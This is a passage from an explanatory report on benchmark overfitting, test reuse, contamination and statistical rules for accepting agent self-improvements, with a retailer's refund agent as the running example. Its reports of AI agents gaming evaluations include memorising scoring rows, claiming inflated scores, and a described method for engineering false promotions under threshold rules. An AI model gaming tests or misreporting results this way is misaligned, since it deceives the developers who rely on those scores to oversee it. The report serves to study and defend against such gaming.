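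At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Reproducers, this time with descriptions of up to 128 tokens, fell more than 5% short at all 38 and at 6 of the other 64. The test therefore detected every case of serious overfitting, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. But training directly on the test data is an extreme form of misuse, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect overfitting by a team that had slowly tuned its prompt to 200 familiar tasks.

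Agents can also exploit a test without being encouraged to. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two leading agents the same programming task and let them work unsupervised to improve a score. One of them repeatedly memorised the rows that the program used to score it. It stopped once the researchers disclosed that they were also using held-out data.

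### How much the theory guarantees

Under one-bit feedback, Bertran and colleagues can put a firm limit on the error of every improved model. With the confidence level fixed in advance, the error at the j-th improvement is at most

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j ÷ δ_j) ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of validation examples, δ_j is the accepted probability that the limit fails at the jth improvement, and N_j is the number of feedback sequences that could have led to that improvement. The first model always counts as an improvement, so if the agent may run T tests, N_j is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 tests.

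The experiment used an n of 5,000 for the smallest datasets and allowed 50 tests and seven improvements. For 95% confidence overall, δ_j is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. At the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible sequences, and the logarithm is 22.1. Dividing it by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a limit of 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. At the first improvement, the limit is 2.4 points.

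The same calculation with 500 examples gives limits of 7.5 points at the first improvement and 14.9 at the seventh. A sharper version of the formula applies to pass-or-fail results like the refund team's. If the team had tested 40 configurations with one-bit feedback and reached 88% on its 200 tasks at the seventh improvement, this version would guarantee only that the true rate was above about 69%. The guarantee would also require the team to have set the maximums of 40 tests and seven improvements in advance.

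These limits are worst cases, and the actual gaps between scores on validation and unseen data in the one-bit experiment were 0 to 1.9 points. The corresponding limit for 32-token descriptions is even looser, about 20 points with 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because it is calculated as if every string of tokens were equally plausible. Neither limit applies if the model memorised the validation data during its original training.

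### Agents that choose their own tests

Reuse can also lead developers to release a worse system. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents wrote programs that play games and chose how to test them. In one game, a number called a seed determines each level, and the final exam used 80 seeds the agents had never seen. In 65 of 91 sessions, the agent's last round of tests included no new seed. The scores the agents finally claimed were higher than their exam scores in 18 of 21 cases, although the scores they had measured earlier were not consistently too high.

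To isolate the effect of reuse, Huang and Xiao paused sessions midway and continued each one in two copies, one with the old test seeds and one with new seeds. With Claude Fable 5, new seeds raised the success rate of the finished program by 12.4 points on average, and the copy with new seeds did better in all nine completed pairs. Three more pairs did not finish. New seeds had no clear benefit for two other models. One had mostly reached the maximum score before the split, and the other sometimes didn't use the tests.

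Some declines during a long search have causes other than reuse. Earlier studies had found that agents competing in past Kaggle competitions did worse if they searched for longer, and researchers blamed overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) reproduced the problem with agents that scored their own work on changing subsets of the data. These agents finished ahead of about 57% of human competitors after 24 hours and did no better after 72 hours. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden examples, the agents finished ahead of 72% of competitors after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. Choosing the final model on examples that the search had used worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen ones.

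Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from unreliable scoring. This is plausible, but their procedure also hid the answers and stopped agents from reporting their own scores, so it can't separate the effects of unreliable scoring from those of cheating. They warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

### Why markets and benchmarks seem to differ

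Backtests have a much worse record than ImageNet. The strategies that investment banks sold to clients lost most of their Sharpe ratio in live trading, although selection was not the only cause. One likely reason for the contrast is that the differences between image classifiers are large compared with the noise in their scores. A rough calculation, treating the errors of the two candidates as independent, shows how much this matters:

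| Comparison | True difference | Standard error of the difference | Difference ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies with Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0, ten years of data | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Classifiers with 75% and 70% accuracy, 10,000 images | 5 points | 0.6 points | 7.9 |
| Agents with 75% and 70% success, 500 tasks | 5 points | 2.8 points | 1.8 |
| Agents with 75% and 70% success, 200 tasks | 5 points | 4.5 points | 1.1 |

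With 200 tasks, the refund team is in about the same position as an investor with ten years of prices. Comparing the agents task by task would help, and a jump from 70% to 90% would be clear even on 200 tasks. The risk of overfitting is greatest late in development, when the remaining gains are small and the developers have seen the tasks many times.

Reusing a benchmark may cause less overfitting when the candidates are similar. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, which allows a test set to be reused more times before overfitting occurs. They left open whether this applies to other kinds of task. Agent configurations tested on the same tasks also have correlated scores, but none of these studies measured how much this reduces overfitting to an agent benchmark.

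A short description protects against overfitting only if it is short relative to the amount of data. Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 monthly trading rules on random prices, and the best one looked profitable even though 13 or 14 bits are enough to pick out any of them. By Arora and Zhang's formula, the same description allows about seven times as much error on 200 tasks as on 10,000.

An agent's configuration may also be much harder to summarise than a recipe for training a model. If the refund developers add an instruction for every failed ticket, the prompt could run to several pages. Bertran and colleagues did not test prompts or harnesses of this kind, and their ordinary experiments used at least 5,000 validation examples. The retailer could try a version of their test by having a developer who has never seen the tasks rebuild the agent from a short summary of the winning configuration.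 If the rebuilt agent did much worse, the original might be overfit, but the summary might also have left out a rule that real customers need.

A more direct check is to test the final agent once on 200 tasks that the developers have never seen. At a success rate of 88%, the standard error would be about 2.3 points.

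## What acceptance rule works when an agent runs the search itself?

Luo and colleagues, who found that two automated research systems favour experiments with good test results, also measured how strong this preference is. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, run several versions of a research project, and a scoring component then chooses which version to develop or report. The researchers gave this component five finished versions that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked the component to choose again. A sound choice would ignore the test scores, so reversing them should have made no difference. Over 200 trials in each condition, it made a large one:

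| | Chose the best version on training and validation data | Chose the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original scores | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, original scores | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | 31.5% | 49% |

This fault is hard to catch afterwards. Even with the logs and code, the automated reviewer missed a third of the projects that had it and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones. It is safer to control which results the system may accept while it searches.

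### Searches that nobody counts

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular design in which an agent edits a program, runs a five-minute test, keeps the change if the score improved, and repeats this all night. By morning it may have run a hundred trials or more, each shaped by earlier results. Zhang argues that this design works well in machine learning, where a better validation score usually means a better model, but produces large numbers of false discoveries in trading.

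A greedy rule, which keeps every change that raises the score, leads to false promotions, in which a candidate replaces the current version without being any better. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this happens when language-model agents rewrite their own harnesses. On tests of question answering and programming, an average of 46% of the changes that the greedy rule accepted were false promotions. Runs also lost some of their earlier gains, and the worst drop averaged about 5 percentage points.

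A significance test on each candidate helps, but it doesn't limit errors over a whole run. *PACE* (2026) limits the chance of a false promotion for each candidate separately. With a 5% limit, an agent that proposes 200 worthless candidates could still have an average of ten promoted.

### REUSE: the agent learns only the decision

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a rule for agents that have to test on the same tasks in every round. A separate program compares each candidate with the current version, task by task, and reports to the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any. The agent never sees a score or learns which tasks a candidate failed. It can freely use a separate set of development data.

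Because of this restriction, the evaluation tasks can influence the agent's next candidate only through the sequence of past decisions. For any given sequence, the agent would propose the same candidate whatever the tasks were, so a standard test of that candidate is valid. REUSE therefore divides one error allowance for the whole run, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise under any sequence. Bertran and colleagues counted feedback sequences in a similar way to limit the error of a score.

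In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, the allowance for each comparison is

δ = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ÷ [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the allowance for the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. K^p counts the possible sequences of winners in those promotions, and the extra factor of K accounts for the candidates now competing. The two fractions divide the allowance among rounds and promotion counts. Each sums to 1 over infinitely many terms, so the search can continue for as long as the developers want.

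Suppose the refund team's agent tests one candidate per round and has reached round 10 with two promotions. The two promotions could have fallen in any of 36 pairs of earlier rounds. The allowance is 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/12 ÷ 36, or about one in a million. REUSE spends half of this on deciding whether to promote the candidate and half on calculating a minimum size for the gain. If the candidate and the current version have different results on 40 of the 200 tasks, the candidate needs to win this many of them:

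| Test | Wins needed out of 40 | Net gain on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test at the 5% level | 26 | 6 points |
| REUSE in round 1 | 29 | 9 points |
| REUSE in round 10, after two promotions | 36 | 16 points |

Sun and colleagues tried the rule on a program that predicts whether a plot of land has a particular type of forest. A small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each acceptance rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples, and used 50,000 other examples to check whether each accepted change really improved the program.

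| Rule | False promotions | Final improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version, keep the best-scoring change | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points |
| Edit one of the four best versions, keep the best-scoring change | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points |
| Test every candidate at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points |
| Apply Bonferroni's correction for 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points |

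REUSE reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero. But it didn't produce a better program than the simplest greedy rule, whose worst false promotion lost only 0.9 points. The advantage of REUSE is that a developer can trust each step, which matters more when a bad change would do serious harm.

REUSE also used 20,000 development examples. The agent improved a draft on those examples and submitted it for evaluation only when it looked clearly better, which happened about four times per run in a follow-up set of ten runs. Sun and colleagues also tried a variant that used the evaluation examples in every round. It also made no false promotions, but it promoted an average of only one candidate per run, compared with 3.2 for the main version. A team without a large development set should therefore expect slow progress.

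The increasing strictness is hard to avoid. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, if the threshold rises too slowly, an agent can engineer a false promotion even when it sees only whether each candidate was accepted or rejected. The agent adds a meaningless random feature to each small real improvement and records which combinations pass. It then puts the random features from those combinations into one candidate, much as a contestant can combine random answer sheets that happened to score well.

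### PROMOTE: only new evidence counts

REUSE is designed to get the most out of a fixed set of tasks, but investors receive new data every trading day. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) bases a different rule on this. Its protocol, PROMOTE, judges a candidate only on returns from after the agent registered it.

The difficulty is deciding when to stop monitoring the results. A test at the 5% level is valid if the researcher chooses the test date in advance. A researcher who checks every day and stops at the first significant result has thousands of chances to get a false positive.

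PROMOTE avoids this problem by treating the test as a bet. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets each day that a strategy will make money. The day's score, Y, is the strategy's return after costs, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The gambler stakes a fraction λ of current wealth, so each day multiplies that wealth by 1 + λY. If λ is 0.2 and the first three scores are 0.5, −0.25 and 1, the $1 becomes 1.10 × 0.95 × 1.20, or about $1.25.

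If the strategy has no edge, its expected score is zero or less every day, so the gambler's wealth doesn't grow on average, however the gambler decides when to stop. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. If that happened in more than one game in 20, the average final wealth would be above $1, which is impossible without an edge. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%. This result is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call the gambler's wealth over time an e-process. Higher wealth is stronger evidence of an edge, and a researcher can check it every day without weakening the guarantee. PROMOTE averages the wealth of five gamblers with different values of λ, so nobody can pick the best bet size afterwards.

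An agent that registers many candidates still has many chances to promote a worthless one by luck. PROMOTE therefore gives each candidate a share of a fixed testing budget when the agent registers it, and the shares can never add up to more than 1. The agent can promote a candidate once the candidate's e-process reaches 1 ÷ (0.05 × share). With 24 equal shares, that threshold is 480. Each worthless candidate then has at most a 5% × 1/24 chance of ever reaching it, so the chance of any false promotion is at most 5%. A candidate with a changed setting counts as new and needs its own share. Dropping a candidate does not free its share for another.

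Benhamou and colleagues tested PROMOTE on 24 combinations of calendar rules, such as buying at the turn of the month, and asset groups. They made 3,000 artificial histories without any pattern by randomly flipping the signs of real daily returns. Repeated ordinary tests promoted at least one worthless rule in 94.5% of the histories. PROMOTE did so in none, partly because the test was easy, as trading costs made most worthless rules lose money on average.

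A second experiment removed that advantage and let an agent choose its candidates. In each of 3,000 simulated programmes, the agent watched 32 series of coin flips and registered up to 12 that had recently done well. Repeated ordinary tests produced a false promotion in 93% of the programmes. Giving every candidate a boundary of 20, regardless of how many there were, reduced this to 18%, and using budget shares reduced it to 1.8%.

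The protection costs a great deal of time. The researchers added a real edge to one rule and measured how long PROMOTE took to find it:

| Added edge per year | Share of histories in which PROMOTE found it | Median time when found |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 trading days (10.2 years) |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 trading days (9.2 years) |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 trading days (6.9 years) |
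| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 trading days (4.2 years) |

On real prices from 2015 to 2026, PROMOTE accepted none of the 24 candidates. The highest e-process reached 1.93, far below the 480 required for acceptance. Repeated ordinary tests accepted a January rule for industry portfolios in 2016, which lost 0.9% a year over the whole period.

### A threshold inside the search

Few investors will wait nine years. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) instead keeps the old price history and applies the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold during the search. After each trial, a program recalculates the threshold by multiplying the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios so far by the expected maximum for that number of trials. A candidate becomes the provisional winner only if it beats the previous best and exceeds the current threshold. To be accepted, it must also exceed the final threshold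 when the search ends. Otherwise, the system reports no certifiable discovery.

Gençay ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on US stocks and exchange-traded funds. All 16 searches without the threshold ended with a reported strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it ended with no discovery. On later data, the 95% confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero, which is consistent with the refusals. But the typical interval extended about 0.9 above and below the estimate, so the threshold could have refused some moderately good strategies. None of the experiments included a strategy with a known edge, so they don't measure how often the threshold rejects a good one.

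The threshold is also less strict than 36 refusals in 37 suggest. Because the threshold is only an average, the best of 100 independent worthless strategies would pass it more than 40% of the time. So few passed probably because the candidates in each search were near-copies of one another. By one measure, 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones, so a threshold set for 100 was much stricter than necessary.

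Putting the threshold inside the search creates a new weakness, because the agent's own trials can lower it. A trial with an average score raises the expected maximum slightly by adding to the count, but it reduces the standard deviation of the scores proportionally more. Suppose 30 trials have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected maximum for 30 trials is 2.07 standard deviations, so the threshold is 1.04. If the agent then tests 30 more strategies that all score exactly the average, the expected maximum rises to 2.35 standard deviations, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35, so the threshold drops to 0.82. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 would have failed before the extra trials and would pass after them.

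Gençay tested two remedies by adding 30 near-average trials to 12 recorded searches. With neither remedy, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and never letting the threshold drop below its previous high prevented it. However, the second remedy makes the rule more conservative, because a few unusually good or bad early trials can raise the threshold for the rest of the search. This gives an agent with a provisional winner a reason to fill its remaining trials with harmless copies instead of exploring.

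There is slight evidence that agents respond to this incentive. When GPT-4.1 saw a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the raw scores and 64% with a threshold that could not fall. Each figure is the median of only three searches, so the differences could be chance.

The threshold can also save money. Gençay tried stopping a search once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search, and they also reported no discovery. Stopping this early could miss a good idea from a later trial.

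### Which rule suits the refund agent?

| | REUSE | PROMOTE | Threshold inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | At most a 5% chance of any false promotion in the run | At most a 5% chance of ever promoting a candidate that never had an edge | No stated error rate |
| Data | One fixed set, reused in every round | New data after each candidate's registration | One fixed history, reused for every trial |
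| Main condition | The agent learns only the decisions | Nobody changes a candidate after registering it | The record includes every trial |
| Main cost | Small gains fail, especially late in a run | Long waits | Unknown number of good candidates refused |

The retailer's 200 tasks are too few for REUSE. If two versions have different results on a fifth of the tasks, detecting a true gain of 5 points in round 10 after two promotions would take about 2,300 tasks. The developers would also have to stop reading the evaluation tasks that their agent fails. Many teams use those failures to decide what to fix next, but the developers could keep a separate set of old tickets for that purpose.

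PROMOTE suits the retailer better than it suits most investors, because a busy shop receives more refund requests in a week than a market has trading days in a year. A candidate could decide each new request alongside the current version without its decision being carried out. It would score 1 if only the candidate was right, −1 if only the current version was right, and 0 otherwise. With a budget for 40 candidates, the boundary would be 800. If only the candidate was right on 12.5% of requests and only the current version on 7.5%, a gambler using the best fixed bet would need about 1,100 requests to reach the boundary. Staff would have to determine the correct outcome only for the roughly 220 requests on which the two versions disagreed, and the same requests could test several candidates at once. This would test the decision to pay, refuse or hand over, but not the conversation, since a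 customer can reply to only one agent.

Gençay's threshold is a poor fit for refund agents because it treats all the variation among scores as luck. That is reasonable for trading strategies that mostly have no edge, but refund agents with different models and prompts can differ greatly in quality. Those real differences would raise the threshold and could block a candidate that was clearly better.

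If the retailer can quickly undo a bad change, it might accept a weaker guarantee in return for faster progress. Gao and colleagues propose TRUST, which also uses e-processes but limits the expected share of accepted changes that make an agent worse by more than a chosen amount. Its tests are the closest to the refund case because they used agents that edit their own harnesses. TRUST cut false promotions from 46% of accepted changes to 2.8%, and its agents ended with the largest average gain of any rule tested, 24.8 points. However, the developers must set in advance how much reusing tasks could inflate a bad candidate's score, and the guarantee fails if they set this too low.

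None of these rules can detect a compromised test. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, a strategy deliberately given access to future prices had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the deflated Sharpe test.

None of these rules guarantees that an improvement will last, either. REUSE's guarantee covers only cases like those in its evaluation set. PROMOTE counts a promotion as correct if the candidate had an edge at some point after registration, even if the edge has since disappeared. One of Zhang's strategies, which sold options expiring the same day, had Sharpe ratios of 2.94 and 3.34 in two successive periods. His system allowed one final test, on about six months of later data, and the ratio fell to 0.26. That period is too short to tell how much of the fall came from selection and how much from a change in the market.

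Benhamou and colleagues suggest that approvals should expire and that each renewal should require new evidence and use a share of the original budget. Under one of their schedules, the boundary for each of 24 candidates would be about 790 for the first approval and 3,160 for the first renewal. Because an e-process grows by multiplication, a strategy with an unchanged edge would need only about 20% more data to pass the higher boundary.

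## Had the model already seen the test?

The strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 35 did so well because researchers had deliberately given it future prices. More often, future information gets into a backtest by accident, an error called look-ahead bias. Investors have standard ways to keep later data away from a trading rule, but these can't remove what a language model learned in training. Agent benchmarks have the same weakness if their tasks and solutions are on the public internet.

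### Keeping the future out of a backtest

Suppose a strategy buys companies whose profits rose in the last quarter of the year. The quarter ends on 31 December, but many companies publish their results in February. A backtest that buys on 1 January uses figures that investors didn't have yet. Point-in-time data prevents this by recording what investors knew on each date, including the original versions of figures that companies later revised. The backtest must also choose from the stocks that were eligible at the time, including companies that later failed. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that omitting the failures distorts returns by 0.1% to 0.9% a year.

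The retailer could make the same mistake with its refund agent. The test tasks come from old tickets, and the retailer's database now shows how staff resolved each one. An agent that looks up the order might find the refund already recorded. To prevent this, the developers would have to restore each order to its state when the customer wrote in.

Test answers can also leak when researchers train a forecasting program on one part of a price history and test it on another. In the disguised market data that Bencsik and colleagues gave to AI agents, the program has to predict each instrument's return over a 20-day period that starts two days later. The periods for two neighbouring days share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so if one day is in the training data and the other is in the test, the program has already been trained on most of the answer.

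Purging removes training examples whose outcomes overlap with the test period. An embargo removes more data next to the test period, because market conditions change slowly and nearby days resemble each other even when their outcomes don't overlap. Bencsik and colleagues left a gap of 41 trading days between the training data and the first scored period.

The agents also had to check their own models before submitting predictions, and some did it badly. In 28 runs, the agent checked its model on randomly chosen days. In 26 of these, the correlation it reported between predictions and outcomes was more than 0.2 higher than the one it later achieved, although typical correlations were only about 0.1. In the 115 runs where the agent checked its model on a later period, the median error in the reported correlation was less than 0.01.

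### Why these precautions fail for language models

Purging and embargo work because researchers control what the program learns from. But a language model's developer has already trained it on text that may describe the test period. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this parametric look-ahead bias because the information is in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A harness that supplies only prices up to March 2021 doesn't remove what the model has already learned about April. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly suppresses later facts.

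Models can remember past markets in detail. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023, such as what Nvidia's closing price was on a particular day. GPT-4o and two other leading models of the time averaged between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question.

A good backtest could therefore reflect reasoning, recall or both, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that the results alone can't separate them. To isolate recall, researchers can compare closely matched models trained with and without later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports these Sharpe ratios from trading on the predictions of three such pairs:

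| Model | Without later text | With later text |
|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Later text raised the ratio by 4% to 70%, but a fourth family of models showed no such gain. All of these models are far smaller than those used in most agents. Larger models probably memorize more, so the effect could be greater for them.

### Trading agents tested on the past

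Both leakage and selection can inflate the test results of language-model trading agents. Developers often tested these agents on a few famous stocks over a few months, which makes it easy to choose a favourable example. Li, Kim and colleagues re-evaluated two of the agents, FinMem and FinAgent, with a testing program called FINSABER. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla over six months from October 2022. In the new test on the same dates, the ratio was 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. Some of the gap may come from details the original study left out, such as trading costs.

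The researchers then extended the test to 2004–2024 and used fixed rules to choose stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time. With five stocks picked at random in each period, buying and holding them gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. With stocks that had recently risen, the ratios were 0.38, 0.10 and 0.03. FinAgent returned 14% a year in that group, against 10% for buy-and-hold, but took much more risk for each dollar it made.

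FINSABER did not remove leakage. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because memory could only have helped the agents. That is a good reason to believe the agents were poor traders, but because the leakage remained, the study can't show how much memory inflated the original results. Its main evidence concerns selection, since the agents' advantage disappeared when the researchers tested them on more stocks and years.

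*Profit Mirage* tried to measure the leakage. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and compared their results for April to September 2021 with those for July to December 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. The researchers attribute the difference to leakage.

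Six months is too short to support such a precise conclusion. All five agents used the same model in the same two periods, so their results aren't five independent confirmations. According to the paper, almost every published agent also fails to beat a random baseline after the cut-off. Yet in the paper's own results for July 2024 to June 2025, three multi-agent systems earned more than buy-and-hold on all six assets tested.

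A smaller experiment in the paper is more convincing because it changed only the training. The researchers gave two small models extra training on market news and prices from 2020 to 2022. The models' accuracy in predicting the first half of 2022 rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other. Their accuracy on data they had not seen fell by about a fifth.

### Trading agents tested on recent or disguised data

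Testing on dates after a model's training cut-off avoids this problem. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 13 models trade 20 large US stocks from 3 March to 30 June 2025. They write in the abstract that most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold, but in their results eight of the 13 earned more. The best returned 2.5%, against 0.4% for buy-and-hold. The simulation did not include trading costs.

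Neither description means much after only 82 trading days, because luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.75 over so short a period. In a second comparison, every agent did worse than buy-and-hold from January to April, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose, with one model moving from last place to first.

Researchers can use a longer history if they disguise it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested agents on Chinese stocks with real or hidden names and dates. When one model received only stock names and no market data, it traded. When it received codes instead of names, it kept its money in cash. But when it had a full set of research tools, its median return was −2.1% with real names and dates and −1.8% with both hidden. Memory affected the model's stated reasons for its trades much more than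 it affected its returns.

Bencsik and colleagues disguised data on futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Each row gave 178 measurements for one instrument on one day, without the instrument's name or the date. In one part of the study, agents started with a virtual $10, built forecasting models and bet on their own predictions in four rounds, each covering about a year. The payout depended on how accurate and original the predictions were. On average, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 made 20.2% and those running Kimi K3 made 11.1%. Those running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 2.2%, partly because half of them never bet. The platform's own benchmark model made 28.2%, more than any agent.

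Memory seems unlikely to have produced these returns, though the researchers did not test whether a model could identify the period from the measurements. They also run the platform and built the benchmark that beat the agents.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

AI researchers call it contamination when benchmark tasks or their solutions get into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was especially vulnerable to this because its 500 tasks came from public software projects that had also published the fixes. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it, citing contamination and faulty tasks.

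The company became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included this setting and the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Google's model reproduced both when given little more than the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The announcement shows that the models had seen some of the test, but it doesn't give the number of contaminated tasks or how many points contamination added to any score.

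Contamination also makes faulty tasks more misleading. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in tasks that make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass these only by having memorized the original fix, and all the other tasks were sound, a model that hadn't memorized any fixes could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so such a model could beat it by only about three percentage points.

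OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, after its checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination there and no model could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, responds to this history by proposing a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would require operators to publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

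An agent can also find an answer during the test. A coding agent could look up the published fix online or find it in a copy of the project that includes its later history. Test developers can block both routes. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent has no internet access, and the test environment leaves out the source code and its history. Blocking internet access makes the test less realistic, because programmers usually let coding agents search the web.

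To catch agents that copied answers, Bencsik and colleagues also left a file of fake ones where an agent searching the computer would find it. No agent's answers matched the fake ones suspiciously well.

### Four ways to test without memory

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Outsiders can't check them for faults | Whether someone has leaked them |
| Tasks written after the training cut-off | Few tasks, which soon go out of date | Whether a new task closely resembles an old one |
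| Disguised tasks | Useful information disappears with the names | Whether a model can recognise the case anyway |
| Questions with no answer yet | Waiting for the answers | Whether forecasting skill carries over to other work |

**Private tasks.** For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 coding tasks, then published 24 and kept 76 private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of seven models, with 67.3%. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, and the best configuration solved 38.8% of its tasks. It has only ten tasks, so the choice of tasks alone could give that figure a standard error of up to 15 percentage points, no matter how many times the agents repeat them. Testing a model usually means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, so whether they stay private depends on what that company does with them.

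**Tasks written after the cut-off.** Each new model has a later cut-off, which shortens the period usable for testing until researchers collect more data. They could instead train a model only on text from before the test period, but *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) estimates that this would cost millions of dollars for a single leading model. The same paper reports that its method for detecting and removing remembered predictions afterwards was too unreliable to use.

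**Disguised tasks.** Zhu and colleagues tested their disguise by asking ten models to identify the stock and date. The best model both included the right stock in its five guesses and came within seven trading days of the date in only 1.5% of cases. But hiding a company's name also hides its industry, suppliers and competitors, and *MemGuard-Alpha* cites research in which this did more harm than the bias it removed. A coding task is harder to disguise because the agent needs to read the code.

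No model can remember an outcome that hasn't happened, so some tests use questions with no answer yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade live for 50 days and found that success in one market did not carry over to another. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* tests models on official economic figures before each figure is released. It also cites a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, in which combined forecasts from language models that looked up relevant information came close to those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

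The retailer already has private tasks, since its old tickets were never online. They would stop being a fair test if the developers used them to train the model or put them in its prompt as examples. New refund requests avoid this problem if the agent decides each one before staff do, and a busy shop would have enough of them within days.

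## What can a test show about conditions it did not include?

Even if the retailer tests its agent on new refund requests, the result covers only the kinds of request that customers sent that week. Developers sometimes say that an agent "works out of distribution", meaning that it handles cases unlike those in its training or tests. The claim can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

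The most modest claim is that the agent will handle new cases of the same kind. For example, next week's customers will return different items for the usual reasons. The agent's performance on a random sample of recent requests is good evidence for this claim, and the standard error shows how precise the estimate is.

A stronger claim is that the agent will handle new kinds of task or new tools, for example if the retailer starts selling phone contracts or replaces its payment software. Testing it on more tickets about existing products, such as kettles, won't show whether it can. The developers could build the agent without tickets from one product category, test it on that category, and repeat this for each of the others. If the agent copes with four categories out of five, they have only five observations about new categories, even if they ran 200 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for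 the share of new categories it could handle runs from 28% to over 99%.

The hardest claim to support is that the agent will cope with rare or hostile conditions, such as a courier strike or an organised fraud. A random sample may contain no such cases, so someone has to construct them. The failure rate on constructed cases isn't the rate to expect in use, because nobody knows how often such cases will arise. Fraudsters also choose what to send and will reuse any story that works. The developers can report only which attacks they tried, how hard they looked, and what happened.

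### How investors test for changed conditions

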